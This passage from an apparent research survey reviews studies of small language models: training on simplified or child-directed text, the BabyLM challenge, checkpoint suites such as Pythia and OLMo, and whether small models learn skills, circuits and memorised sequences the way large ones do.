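| 79 million | 68.9 / 68.8 | 70.7 / 70.4 | 38.8 / 38.1 |
| 124 million | 68.9 / 69.7 | 71.6 / 71.3 | 38.1 / 38.9 |
| 256 million | 69.8 / 70.3 | 72.4 / 72.5 | 42.1 / 38.8 |
| 500 million | 71.2 / 70.8 | 72.2 / 72.6 | 41.0 / 34.0 |

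The simplified pages don't help at 28 million parameters on any of these three measures, though they should help most at that size if small networks need easy language. The original pages give better science results at five of the six sizes, perhaps because rewriting loses detail, but the margin varies irregularly and Velasco and Roque used only one seed for pretraining. On a supplementary set of grammar tests, the simplified pages gave better results at every size, by 0.7 to 3.1 points.

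Velasco and Roque do report one advantage for small models. As the models shrink, perplexity rises more slowly on the simplified text. But they measure the rise by subtracting perplexities, which exaggerates it on harder text. If shrinking the model adds 0.5 to the loss on both corpora, perplexity rises from 20 to 33 where the loss was 3.0, but only from 12 to 20 where it was 2.5. Part of the reported difference could therefore come from comparing perplexities rather than losses.

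The rewriting also replaced human authors with Llama, so any difference between the two columns could come from either the simpler language or the change of author. This matters less where the scores are equal, since the two effects would have had to cancel out at each of those model sizes. A bigger limitation is that Velasco and Roque didn't have the models write anything. Their simplified corpus is machine-written in easy language but covers broad subjects, so a sample of prose from the 28-million-parameter model would have been good evidence on whether TinyStories works because its subject matter is narrow.

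### Talk with young children

Many psychologists have held that the way adults speak to children is especially good for learning a language. In 2021, Huebner and colleagues trained a model called BabyBERTa, and its results seemed to show that this is also true for language models. After training on 5 million tokens of speech to children, it did about as well on grammar as a much larger model trained on 30 billion tokens of text for adults. The speech came from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and the people around them.

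Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 separately on five datasets of about 29 million words each. They tested the resulting models on Zorro, a set of minimal pairs with vocabulary suited to children. The model trained on CHILDES, a collection of child-directed speech, scored 78.3 percent, compared with 78.2 for Wikipedia, 81.0 for film and television subtitles, and 82.9 for a mixture that included all three kinds of text. The CHILDES model scored lowest on a test of word meaning.

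The fifth source, TinyDialogues, consists of conversations with children that GPT-4 invented. After training on it, GPT-2 scored 78.5 percent on grammar, almost the same as after training on the real conversations in CHILDES, but it did much better on word meaning. With RoBERTa, a network that learns to fill in missing words, the invented conversations also led to grammar scores about 20 points higher. These gains may not be due to GPT-4's authorship, because the invented children were evenly spread over the ages of 2, 5, 10 and 15, while about 90 percent of CHILDES involves children aged 2 to 5. Feng and colleagues also divided the two corpora into training examples differently.

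They also tried presenting CHILDES in the order a child would hear it. GPT-2 scored 75.6 percent with the youngest children's conversations first, 77.6 with the oldest first and 76.9 in random order. The largest gap is 2.0 points, and the standard deviation across seeds is 1.1 to 1.3 points, so three seeds per order can't reliably show that order matters. If order does matter, these scores are evidence against starting with the simplest speech.

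*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared training on CHILDES with training on the same amount of Wikipedia text in English, French and German, using 2.3 to 4.3 million words per language. In English, next-token models trained on either source scored 61 percent on BLiMP. The CHILDES models scored higher on Zorro (76 percent to 69) and lower on a test of subject-verb agreement (60 percent to 71). Their advantage on Zorro came partly from items involving questions, and questions make up 40 percent of the English CHILDES data.

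Word frequency can also distort such tests. One item in the agreement test uses "smiles", a verb that appears 180 times in the CHILDES data and 19 times in the Wikipedia data. A model may get the item right because it has seen the word often, even if it has learned little about agreement. Padovani and colleagues therefore built new items from common and rare words that occur in both corpora. They changed only the noun within each pair, as in "the resident awaits" and "the residents awaits". One set of items followed the word frequencies of CHILDES, and another followed those of Wikipedia. Even on the CHILDES set, the Wikipedia models scored higher, with 72 percent against 63 in English, 86 against 78 in French and 83 against 73 in German.

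CHILDES is the simpler corpus by Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's measure. In English, the number of distinct three-word sequences is 28 percent of the total in CHILDES and 68 percent in Wikipedia. Yet models trained on CHILDES learned agreement less well. These results are compatible because Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured how well a model imitates its own training text, while Padovani and colleagues measured how it handles sentences that somebody else designed. A repetitive corpus may be easy to imitate because it requires few general rules. Padovani and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and found that models whose answers depended more on word frequency tended to be less accurate, but the correlation was weak (−0.34, with a p-value of 0.10).

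### The BabyLM competition

The yearly BabyLM Challenge, first held in 2023, limits a model's training text to 100 million words in its Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. A person hears roughly 100 million words while growing up. Entrants can choose their own text or use the organisers' corpus. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists the contents of the larger corpus for 2025 as 29 million words from CHILDES, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia and 9 million from recorded conversations between adults. The language is fairly easy, but people wrote or spoke all of it, and it is far more varied than TinyStories.

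The tests include a set of language tasks for which models get further training, questions about everyday knowledge, puzzles about which objects are in which box, and BLiMP. Since 2025, the organisers have also scored how closely models resemble people, for example by testing how well they predict which words slow readers down and whether they form the past tense of invented verbs as people do.

Curriculum learning, which usually means training on easy text first, was the most popular approach among the 64 models entered in the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). It was the most popular again in 2025. The winners have mostly changed the network or the training task instead. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns both to predict the next token and to fill in missing ones. In 2025, the prize for language tasks in the Strict track went to a diffusion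 model, which learns to restore text with many words missing. The Strict-Small winner concentrates on the missing words that are hardest for it to predict.

Progress in 2025 was modest. The organisers set a new limit of ten passes through the data, because longer training had given well-funded teams an advantage in 2024, and retrained GPT-BERT under that limit as a baseline. On the language tasks in Strict, the best version of this baseline scored 63.0, higher than the winning entry's 58.4. In Strict-Small, the winner beat the baseline by 58.3 to 57.3. The winning entry among those that used feedback from a larger model during training, a new option that year, scored 0.3 points above its baseline.

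In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a track in the 2026 edition for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. The results are due at a workshop in Budapest in late October. They also cleaned the corpus after an analysis found that it had a higher share of toxic and hateful sentences than the training text of BERT, a widely used older model.

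### Small in which sense?

A 33-million-parameter model trained on the LlamaTales stories has enough capacity to learn nearly everything in its corpus, and its prose scores almost as high as the training text. A model of the same size trained on web pages lacks the capacity to learn most of its corpus. Only the web model resembles a scaled-down general model, which is trained on the same broad material as a large one but has less capacity to learn it.

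The story model also does well only on text like its training corpus. When Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick prompted models trained on the adult stories with the opening of a children's story, coherence fell sharply, although the same Llama had written both collections. Such a model is still useful for studying how a network keeps track of characters or makes a verb agree with its subject, because it does these things and is easy to analyze. It is a poor guide to how much mathematics to add to a general model's training text, since that depends on what else the network would no longer have the capacity to learn.

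BabyLM models are small in a third sense, because they are trained on little text. Some of them match a 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP, so 100 million words can teach a good deal of grammar. But when the organisers put examples of a task in the prompt, the models couldn't reliably learn from them. Charpentier and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the network components that make this possible form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, whereas a Strict entry may train on at most a billion words, counting repeats.

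## Which model families publish their training checkpoints, and what can be done with them?

Researchers who cannot afford to train large models can study a *checkpoint suite*, a family of models released with many checkpoints from each training run. The largest model in Pythia, the best-known suite, has 12 billion parameters (including embeddings), hundreds of times as many as most models trained on TinyStories.

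### What a suite needs

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) sets out what a suite of models needs for scientific work. The models and training data should be public, the settings should be documented, and researchers should be able to tell exactly which text a model had seen by each checkpoint. The models should span several orders of magnitude in size, share one design, and train on the same data in the same order. If the data or its order varied, a difference between a small model and a large one could come from the data instead of the size, which is a problem of internal validity.

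They found no existing suite that met all these conditions. GPT-2 came only as finished models. The OPT model with the fewest checkpoints had two, and the BLOOM model with the fewest had eight.

For many questions, a suite also needs closely spaced checkpoints early in training, when models change fastest, and repeated runs with different seeds, to separate the effects of the recipe from chance.

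### Pythia

The original Pythia suite has eight sizes: 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion, all including embeddings. EleutherAI later added models of 14 and 31 million. Each model trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in total, on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. The training software saved the random starting weights, then ten checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps, for a total of 1 + 10 + 143 = 154 checkpoints per model.

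The original eight sizes also come in a second version, trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. This left 207 billion tokens, so these models went through the data about one and a half times. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from removing the duplicates.

As with TinyStories, the names of the smallest models are a poor guide to the size of the network. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) count 1.2 million parameters outside the embedding tables in the 14-million-parameter model and 11.3 billion in the 12-billion-parameter model. The largest model is therefore about 840 times the size of the smallest when embeddings are counted, and about 9,500 times when they are left out. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving embeddings out of the parameter count for most analyses.

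The 70-million-parameter Pythia model was called Pythia 19M until January 2023. In March 2023, the developers replaced the whole suite with a retrained version that uses more consistent settings and includes early checkpoints, so an older paper may describe different weights from the current ones.

### What consistency cost

Biderman and colleagues prioritized consistency across their models over performance. Every model runs the attention and feedforward parts of each layer in parallel, although earlier work advised against this for models under 6 billion parameters. They also trained every model with the same batch size, which is four to eight times the usual size for models under a billion parameters. To their surprise, the models scored about as well as OPT models of the same size, so these choices seem to have done little harm to performance.

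Because models of every size trained on the same number of tokens, comparing their final checkpoints mixes the effect of size with the effect of training far past the compute-optimal point. The 70-million-parameter model trained on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, while the 12-billion-parameter model trained on about 25, close to the Chinchilla ratio of 20.

Researchers can pick earlier checkpoints of the small models instead. The 410-million-parameter model reaches 20 tokens per parameter at about step 4,000. But the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, falls gradually over the full 143,000 steps and is still near its peak at that point. A run planned to end there would already have lowered the learning rate and would probably have reached a lower loss.

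### Rerunning part of the training

Researchers who have the code, the data order, the checkpoints and the optimizer state can go back to a point in training, change one thing and run the rest again. The optimizer state holds running averages of recent weight updates, and restarting without it would itself disturb training.

To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues took four models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and restarted each from a checkpoint 7 percent before the end of training. They then continued training on the same text, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. All four models became less stereotyped on WinoBias, a test of whether a model links pronouns to occupations by stereotype. The largest went past neutral and began to favour the anti-stereotypical pronoun.

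The original run shows the outcome without the data change, and rerunning the last 7 percent of training takes only 7 percent of the compute. But the rerun estimates the effect of changing the data late in training, and the same change from the start might have a different effect.

A known data order also lets researchers answer some questions without training any new models. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models better memorise text they saw more recently by prompting the 12-billion-parameter model with the first 32 tokens of its training sequences and checking whether it reproduced the next 32. The memorised sequences were spread evenly over the run, so putting sensitive text early in training wouldn't keep a model from memorising it.

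The same kind of rerun is possible with OLMo 2, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of the 1-billion-parameter model's second training stage, starting from the model and optimizer state at the end of the first. The rerun follows Ai2's original data order but replaces some chunks of text.

### Ten runs of the same recipe

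A rerun shows what one change does to one model, but another seed might have produced a different model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine more runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, including embeddings). The 45 runs have 154 checkpoints each, nearly 7,000 in total. The seed in these runs changes both the starting weights and the order and grouping of the text, so either could cause a difference between two runs.

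On multiple-choice tests where the models beat chance, runs of the same size with different seeds mostly end with similar accuracy, but their individual answers vary much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measure agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. It settles at about 0.5. On a test with four options and evenly spread answers, that means two runs choose the same option for about five questions in eight. A single run is therefore decent evidence of average accuracy but poor evidence of whether such models can answer a particular question.

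Agreement is highest, at about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models have barely begun to learn. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all fall back on the same wrong answers at that stage. Measures of gender bias vary widely between seeds throughout training, which the researchers attribute to unreliable tests.

Two of the 50 runs, counting the original five, are outliers. In both, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, the training loss suddenly spiked. Two runs are too few to show that instability grows with size. If it does, users of a suite with only one run at each larger size have little way to tell whether that run is typical. Users of the smaller models can check by comparing a run with other seeds. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares five sizes using only the seed-3 runs, so its largest model is one of the two outliers.

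van der Wal and colleagues also looked for early signs of trouble in the weights. They computed statistics such as the overall size of the weights at each checkpoint, then sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs go through the states in order, while the outliers leave the usual sequence long before their scores drop. The time spent in each state accounts for 99 percent of the variation in final scores at 410 million parameters. It still accounts for over 95 percent when the states are defined on models of 31 to 160 million.

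That figure depends heavily on one bad run, so it is less impressive than it looks. Seed 4 is 2.8 standard deviations below the mean in the values listed for each seed, which appear to be predicted scores, while seed 3 is only 0.6 below. Recognising seed 4 alone explains about four fifths of the variation. The prediction also requires at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and stopping a bad run that late would save little compute.

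Earlier suites that repeat training with different seeds cover fewer model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues list ten runs of GPT-2 at two sizes, with 600 checkpoints each, and 25 runs of BERT at one size, most of them without intermediate checkpoints. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models in 2024 but did not release the checkpoints.

### Newer suites

Newer models train on far more text than Pythia's 300 billion tokens. The table gives model sizes as the developers name them. Amber and Crystal come from LLM360, a project for fully open models, and SmolLM3 comes from Hugging Face.

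| Suite | Sizes | Pretraining tokens | Public checkpoints | Runs per size | Open data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion (10 sizes) | 0.3 trillion | 154 per run, 11 of them before step 1,000 | 10 up to 410 million, then 1 | yes |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 3.9 trillion (7 billion) | several between steps 150 and 900 (7 billion) | 1 | yes |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | 5.9 and 5.5 trillion | step 0, then none until step 1,000 | 1 | yes |
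| Amber | 7 billion | 1.3 trillion | numbered in sequence, 3 to 4 billion tokens apart | 1 | yes |
| Crystal | 7 billion | – | numbered separately for each training phase | 1 | yes |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | about 10 trillion before the last stage | every 40,000 steps | 1 | yes |

OLMo 3 is the most complete of the newer releases. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe training the base model in three stages. After the main pretraining, they trained it on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and questions, and then on long documents. They published the data and intermediate checkpoints for each stage. They also name Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 as fully open families.

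Repeating such runs would be expensive. Training the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Training it again with nine more random seeds would cost about $25 million.

None of the newer suites in the table covers nearly as wide a range of sizes as Pythia. Ai2's DataDecide models cover many small sizes, but their purpose is to compare training corpora. Researchers therefore still use Pythia to study the effect of size, although its training text is old and its training runs are short by current standards. The small models are also weak. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) leaves out every Pythia model below 410 million parameters because of poor performance, which leaves only one of the sizes trained with multiple random seeds.

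Researchers can check a Pythia finding on OLMo 2, as He, Shen and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning to Read Out*. The two families differ in architecture, tokenizer, data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Seeing the same result in both is good evidence that it doesn't depend on one recipe. If it appears in only one, any of these differences could be the reason.

### Missing the start of training

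He and colleagues found that Pythia's output table reorganises between about 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training, or roughly steps 512 to 1,600. Even Pythia has only two checkpoints in that range. They chose not to use OLMo 3 because it has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000.

How much this gap matters depends on what determines when the reorganisation happens. In Pythia, it was over after about 3.3 billion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model reads about 4.2 million tokens per step, so by step 1,000 it has already seen 4.2 billion. If the timing depends on the number of tokens seen, OLMo 3's checkpoints miss the reorganisation entirely. If it happens at a fixed share of the run, it would fall between about steps 5,700 and 15,600, where OLMo 3 has checkpoints.

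SmolLM3's checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart, nearly a third of Pythia's entire training run, so they can be used to study slow changes late in training but not the beginning. Amber's checkpoints are closely spaced, but they are labeled by checkpoint number rather than training step, and papers number them differently. He et al. list labels from 0 to 359, while *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) lists a checkpoint 410 at 1.3 trillion tokens.

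### Wrong files under the right labels

Some published checkpoints don't contain the weights their labels indicate. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) reports that for Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, the checkpoints labelled steps 54,000 to 64,000 all contain the final weights. On a graph of test scores, the model would appear to jump to its final ability at step 54,000 and lose it at step 65,000. In addition, 77 of the model's checkpoints include an outdated file, so the weights a researcher gets can depend on which file the software loads.

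Wang, Tang and Qi found a wrong checkpoint at step 116,000 of the 1-billion-parameter model. A study by He and colleagues lists that step among the 32 it uses for this model, but the step comes far too late to affect the study's finding about early training. BLOOM also has mislabeled checkpoints. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) excludes 10 of its 40 checkpoints because they form five identical pairs and nothing shows which label in each pair is correct. Comparing checksums (short codes computed from each file's contents) catches duplicates like these before they affect results.

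### Few checkpoints after pretraining

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through *post-training*. Typically the model first learns from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and sometimes from rewards for answers that software can check (reinforcement learning). Most open developers who publish anything from this process release one model at the end of each stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists such models for OLMo 3 and for OLMo 2 at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

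These releases show which training stage introduced a behaviour, but not whether it appeared suddenly or gradually within that stage. Comparing families is even harder. *Coopshift* (2026) uses a base model, a fine-tuned model and a further-trained model from each of seven families, but each family was fine-tuned on its own example answers, and the methods used in the last stage varied.

There are a few exceptions. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses six intermediate checkpoints that Ai2 released for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant, from steps 60 to 360. *Coopshift* uses intermediate checkpoints for Nemotron-Cascade from a public repository.

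Researchers can also make their own checkpoints when a model's training data and settings are public. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* continued its OLMo 2 rerun through post-training, using the same settings for the altered model and its control. It saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in supervised fine-tuning, every 500 updates in preference training and every 200 steps in reinforcement learning.

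## Do small and large models learn the same things in the same way?

Comparisons of published checkpoints suggest that models with a few hundred million parameters learn simple skills in much the same order as models with more than ten billion. On one well-studied task, Pythia models between 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters also use much the same internal method. Small and large models differ far more in what they memorise. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model can reproduce only 40 percent of the training passages that the 12-billion-parameter one can.

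### The order of learning

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), Xia, Artetxe and colleagues compared six models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters (including embeddings). They tracked each model's perplexity on individual tokens of held-out text and sorted the tokens by whether perplexity was falling, rising or level. Tokens that were level in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after a tenth of its training were also level in the larger models. Most were easy tokens, such as prepositions, articles and punctuation. The smaller models' perplexity was still falling on tokens that were level in the 175-billion-parameter model at that point.

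Perplexity on some tokens rose as the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained. In larger models, perplexity on the same tokens rose and then fell. A researcher with only the smaller model would have had no sign that a larger model would recover.

When Xia and colleagues plotted these token-level curves against overall validation perplexity, the curves for different model sizes largely overlapped. A small model late in training and a large one early in training make similar predictions if their perplexity is the same. The researchers conclude that perplexity is a better guide to a model's behaviour than its size or training compute. If so, a finished small model resembles an early checkpoint of a large one, and it can't show what the large model learns after its perplexity falls below the small model's best.

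The overlap is only partial. The sorting rules cover only about 60 percent of tokens, and Xia and colleagues constructed text on which models of different sizes behave differently. At each token, they subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from those of the 125-million-parameter model and chose among the tokens to which the small model gave higher probability. The results were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". The probability that the smallest model assigned to such text rose throughout training, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model's rose at first and then fell. Models from another family, GPT-Neo, showed the same trend with size.

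*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares 1,418 checkpoints with *n-gram* models, which predict a word by counting how often it followed the previous few words in the training text. A 1-gram model uses only how common each word is, a 2-gram model also uses the previous word, and so on. Early in training, the networks' predictions were closest to those of the 1-gram model, then the 2-gram model, and so on up to 5-grams. Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters all followed this sequence.

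The sequence doesn't depend on attention either. Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer (the usual design, built around attention) and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 on, the three designs' predictions had a correlation of at least 0.93. These runs lasted only about 2 billion tokens, so they cover just the beginning of training. Among the Pythia models, the larger ones moved further away from the short n-grams, perhaps because the small ones lacked the capacity to learn anything better.

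### An implicit curriculum?

N-grams describe predictions on ordinary text, but people usually care more about skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tests whether models acquire skills in a fixed order, using 53 simple tasks and 38 tasks that combine them. For example, one simple task is to turn "run" into "running", and a combined task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING". A model counts as having learned a task at the first checkpoint where its accuracy passes a threshold, which is 80 percent in the main comparison.

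The models come from OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and LLM360, with nominal sizes from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Copying comes first, followed by simple changes to words and finding facts in a passage. World knowledge comes later, and then multi-step arithmetic. The study ranks the tasks by when each model learned them and correlates the rankings for every pair of models. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The 45 correlations range from 0.64 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81.

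Judging by the individual correlations, size seems to matter more than family. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 correlates more strongly with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia (0.92), despite different training data and recipes, than with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 (0.72). The lowest correlation is between the smallest model, the 410-million-parameter Pythia, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Part of this pattern may come from the scoring. All the tasks that a model never learns are tied for last place, so two small models that fail at the same tasks will look alike regardless of what happened earlier in training.

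The consistency also depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. The correlations drop substantially when the threshold is instead a given fraction of each model's own best score. This seems reasonable to me, since a weak model can reach most of its own low best score very early.

 

Models usually learned a combined task no earlier than its parts, but in 22 of 76 cases the model learned the combination before at least one part. The study sampled about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so it can't show the order in which a model learns skills during its first few billion tokens.

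The study also predicted how a model's accuracy on a combined task would develop, using the learning curves of other tasks that the model represents internally in a similar way. These predictions accounted for 68 to 84 percent of the variation on average. Because the curves come from the same model, the method doesn't use a smaller model to forecast a larger one.

### When the output lags behind the network

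Tests like these rely on the model's answers to show when it learned a skill, but those answers can be misleading early in training. The network's last layer produces a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and the output table turns it into scores for the next token. Both develop during training, and He and colleagues found that the hidden state can contain the right information before the output table can use it.

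For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000 rates "is" as more likely than "are". With the output table from the end of training swapped in, the same hidden state gives "are". He and colleagues also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take the hidden state as input. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

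Swapping output tables is not conclusive by itself, because the final table may work well with an early hidden state for incidental reasons. When He and colleagues rotated the final table to align it with the early one, its accuracy on agreement at step 1,000 fell from 92.5 to 56.6 percent. The evidence from ordinary text is stronger. The output table from step 1,000 lowered the loss on hidden states from step 256 by 1.50, and later tables still had an advantage after alignment.

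He and colleagues then trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the output table's learning rate. After 0.27 billion tokens, the run with four times the normal rate had a loss 1.20 lower than the normal run. After 10 billion tokens, when training ended, all the runs' losses were within 0.06 of each other, so an early comparison would have greatly overstated the final advantage. The experiment used one run per setting. The effect may be weaker in larger models, because the output table holds about 42 percent of the parameters at this size, compared with about 10 percent in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

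### An induction head, step by step

Two models can give the same answers by different methods, so researchers also study how each model computes its answers. Each layer has several attention *heads*, which work in parallel and draw on different information from the earlier text. *Induction heads*, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, are among the best understood.

Take the text "Otto Brandt sneezed. Otto", and treat each word as one token. A model with induction heads will probably continue with "Brandt", even if that name never appeared in its training data. It does this in three steps:

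1. At "Brandt", a head in an early layer looks one token back and adds the information "the token before me was Otto" to the hidden state there.
2. At the second "Otto", an induction head in a later layer searches for earlier positions with that information, and finds "Brandt".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Brandt" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next token.

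The search in the later layer depends on the early layer's output, so this method needs at least two layers. It works for any pair of tokens, not just names.

### Do the same circuits form at every size?

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced such mechanisms through Pythia's training. They used four tasks:

- choosing the right name in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" (Mary)
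- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
- choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"

They tested the models' answers at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but searched for circuits only up to 2.8 billion because of the compute required. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. To check a candidate, they ran the model on the original prompt but gave every connection outside the circuit the value it would have on an altered prompt, such as one where Mary gives the drink. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough to do the task. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

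The circuit for the name task works roughly as follows. Induction heads and heads that detect repeated tokens signal that John has appeared twice. A second group of heads uses this signal to steer attention away from John. *Name-mover heads* then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output, while other heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each model's performance passed through each of these steps. From 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that produce the final answer. They stayed fairly steady from the circuit's formation to the end of training. The main exception was that the 160-million-parameter model didn't use the heads that detect repeated tokens. So the same method accounts for much of the performance at each size, but other methods may also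 contribute.

The particular heads changed much more. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12" lost that role just as a head in another layer took it up, and the model's performance hardly changed. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size across the four tasks, and more stable circuit membership. A researcher can therefore reasonably look for a small model's algorithm in a larger one, but shouldn't expect to find it in the corresponding heads.

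The circuits also appeared at similar points in training. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequently useful skills first, which would explain the similar timing, since all Pythia models train on the same text. Larger models did not always learn faster. Models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the name task fastest, while the two largest learned it at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter model.

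This agreement in timing is only approximate, because Pythia has just three checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens. The models also share a batch size and data order, which could help synchronise them. He and colleagues add that some of the scores for individual heads are computed using the output table, which is also changing at about that time.

A more basic limitation is that Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn, and nearly all the models ended with about the same performance. They warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow more varied solutions. A small model has no working circuit for those tasks to compare with a large model's.

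*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines what hidden states represent rather than particular tasks. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state down into features, each of which responds to a narrow range of text. Features for single words, such as "century", were present from the start, while features for broader concepts, such as user authentication in code, formed gradually. The main analysis used the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and the paper reports the same general pattern in models from 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters. That is about an elevenfold range, and a shared pattern of development doesn't show that the models end up with the same features.

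### Looking inside tiny story models

Models trained on simple stories are much smaller than these, and researchers can sometimes read patterns directly from their weights. Finke and colleagues trained two one-layer models with 8 million parameters, more than half of them in the embeddings, on TinyStories and SimpleStories. They used a simplified kind of layer that let them calculate how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. This gives a table of about 10 million numbers, whose largest entries show the strongest word associations.

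In both models, many of the largest entries joined the pieces of a split word, such as "decor" and "ations". The TinyStories model also had strong associations from stock phrases, and the strongest made "once" the first word of a story. Between 6 and 10 percent of that model's outlying entries involved stray characters in the corpus. The SimpleStories model's associations between whole words were more evenly spread. These results show that training text can directly shape a tiny network, but the table excludes attention, so it can't contain anything like an induction head.

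Finke and colleagues also trained probes to recover a story's topic, theme and style from the hidden states of models with 1.25 to 35 million parameters. In all but the smallest model, the probes did better than GPT-4o-mini, which read the story itself. The probes had an advantage, though, because they were trained on labelled stories and GPT-4o-mini was not. In the larger models, accuracy was about 30 percent lower near the first layers, which suggests that the network computes these properties rather than only passing along telltale words.

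In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) used TinyStories to test a way of making networks easier to interpret. During training, extra weights select a few neurons and attention heads for each input and switch off the rest. The model trains both with and without this restriction, and works as an ordinary transformer afterwards. Ferrao and colleagues report that the trained model had smaller circuits for the name task and neurons that were easier to describe, and was only slightly worse at language modelling.

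Their model has 3.6 million parameters by their count, and they don't expect very intricate circuits in anything trained on such simple stories. Even the 70-million-parameter Pythia model never learns the name task, so a small circuit in a far smaller model is only interesting if that model can do the task. The extra weights affect what the network learns from the beginning, so testing the training method at larger scale would require training a general model with it. The experiments by Finke and colleagues stop at 35 million parameters, so they don't test their own findings at larger scale either. The evidence from Pythia makes it plausible that some mechanisms carry over from small models, but it comes from models that were all trained on the same broad text, unlike story models.

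### Can a small model predict what a large one will memorise?

Before an expensive training run, a developer may want to know whether the finished model will recite a particular piece of private text. Ideally, they could find out cheaply by training a small model on the same data and seeing what it recites. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried this with Pythia in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. They identified memorised training sequences with the same 32-token test as the original Pythia study.

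The 12-billion-parameter model memorised 1.62 percent of the roughly 146 million sequences, or about 2.4 million. Biderman and colleagues used *precision* and *recall* to measure how well a smaller model predicts which sequences the large model memorises. Precision is the share of the small model's memorised sequences that the large model also memorised. Recall is the share of the large model's memorised sequences that the small model also memorised.

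Precision and recall can differ widely when a small model is used to predict what a large one will memorise. The 70-million-parameter model had memorised about 490,000 sequences, and the largest model had memorised some 470,000 of them, a precision of 95.6 percent. But the largest model had memorised 2.4 million sequences in total, so recall was only 19.7 percent, and the small model had not memorised the other 1.9 million.

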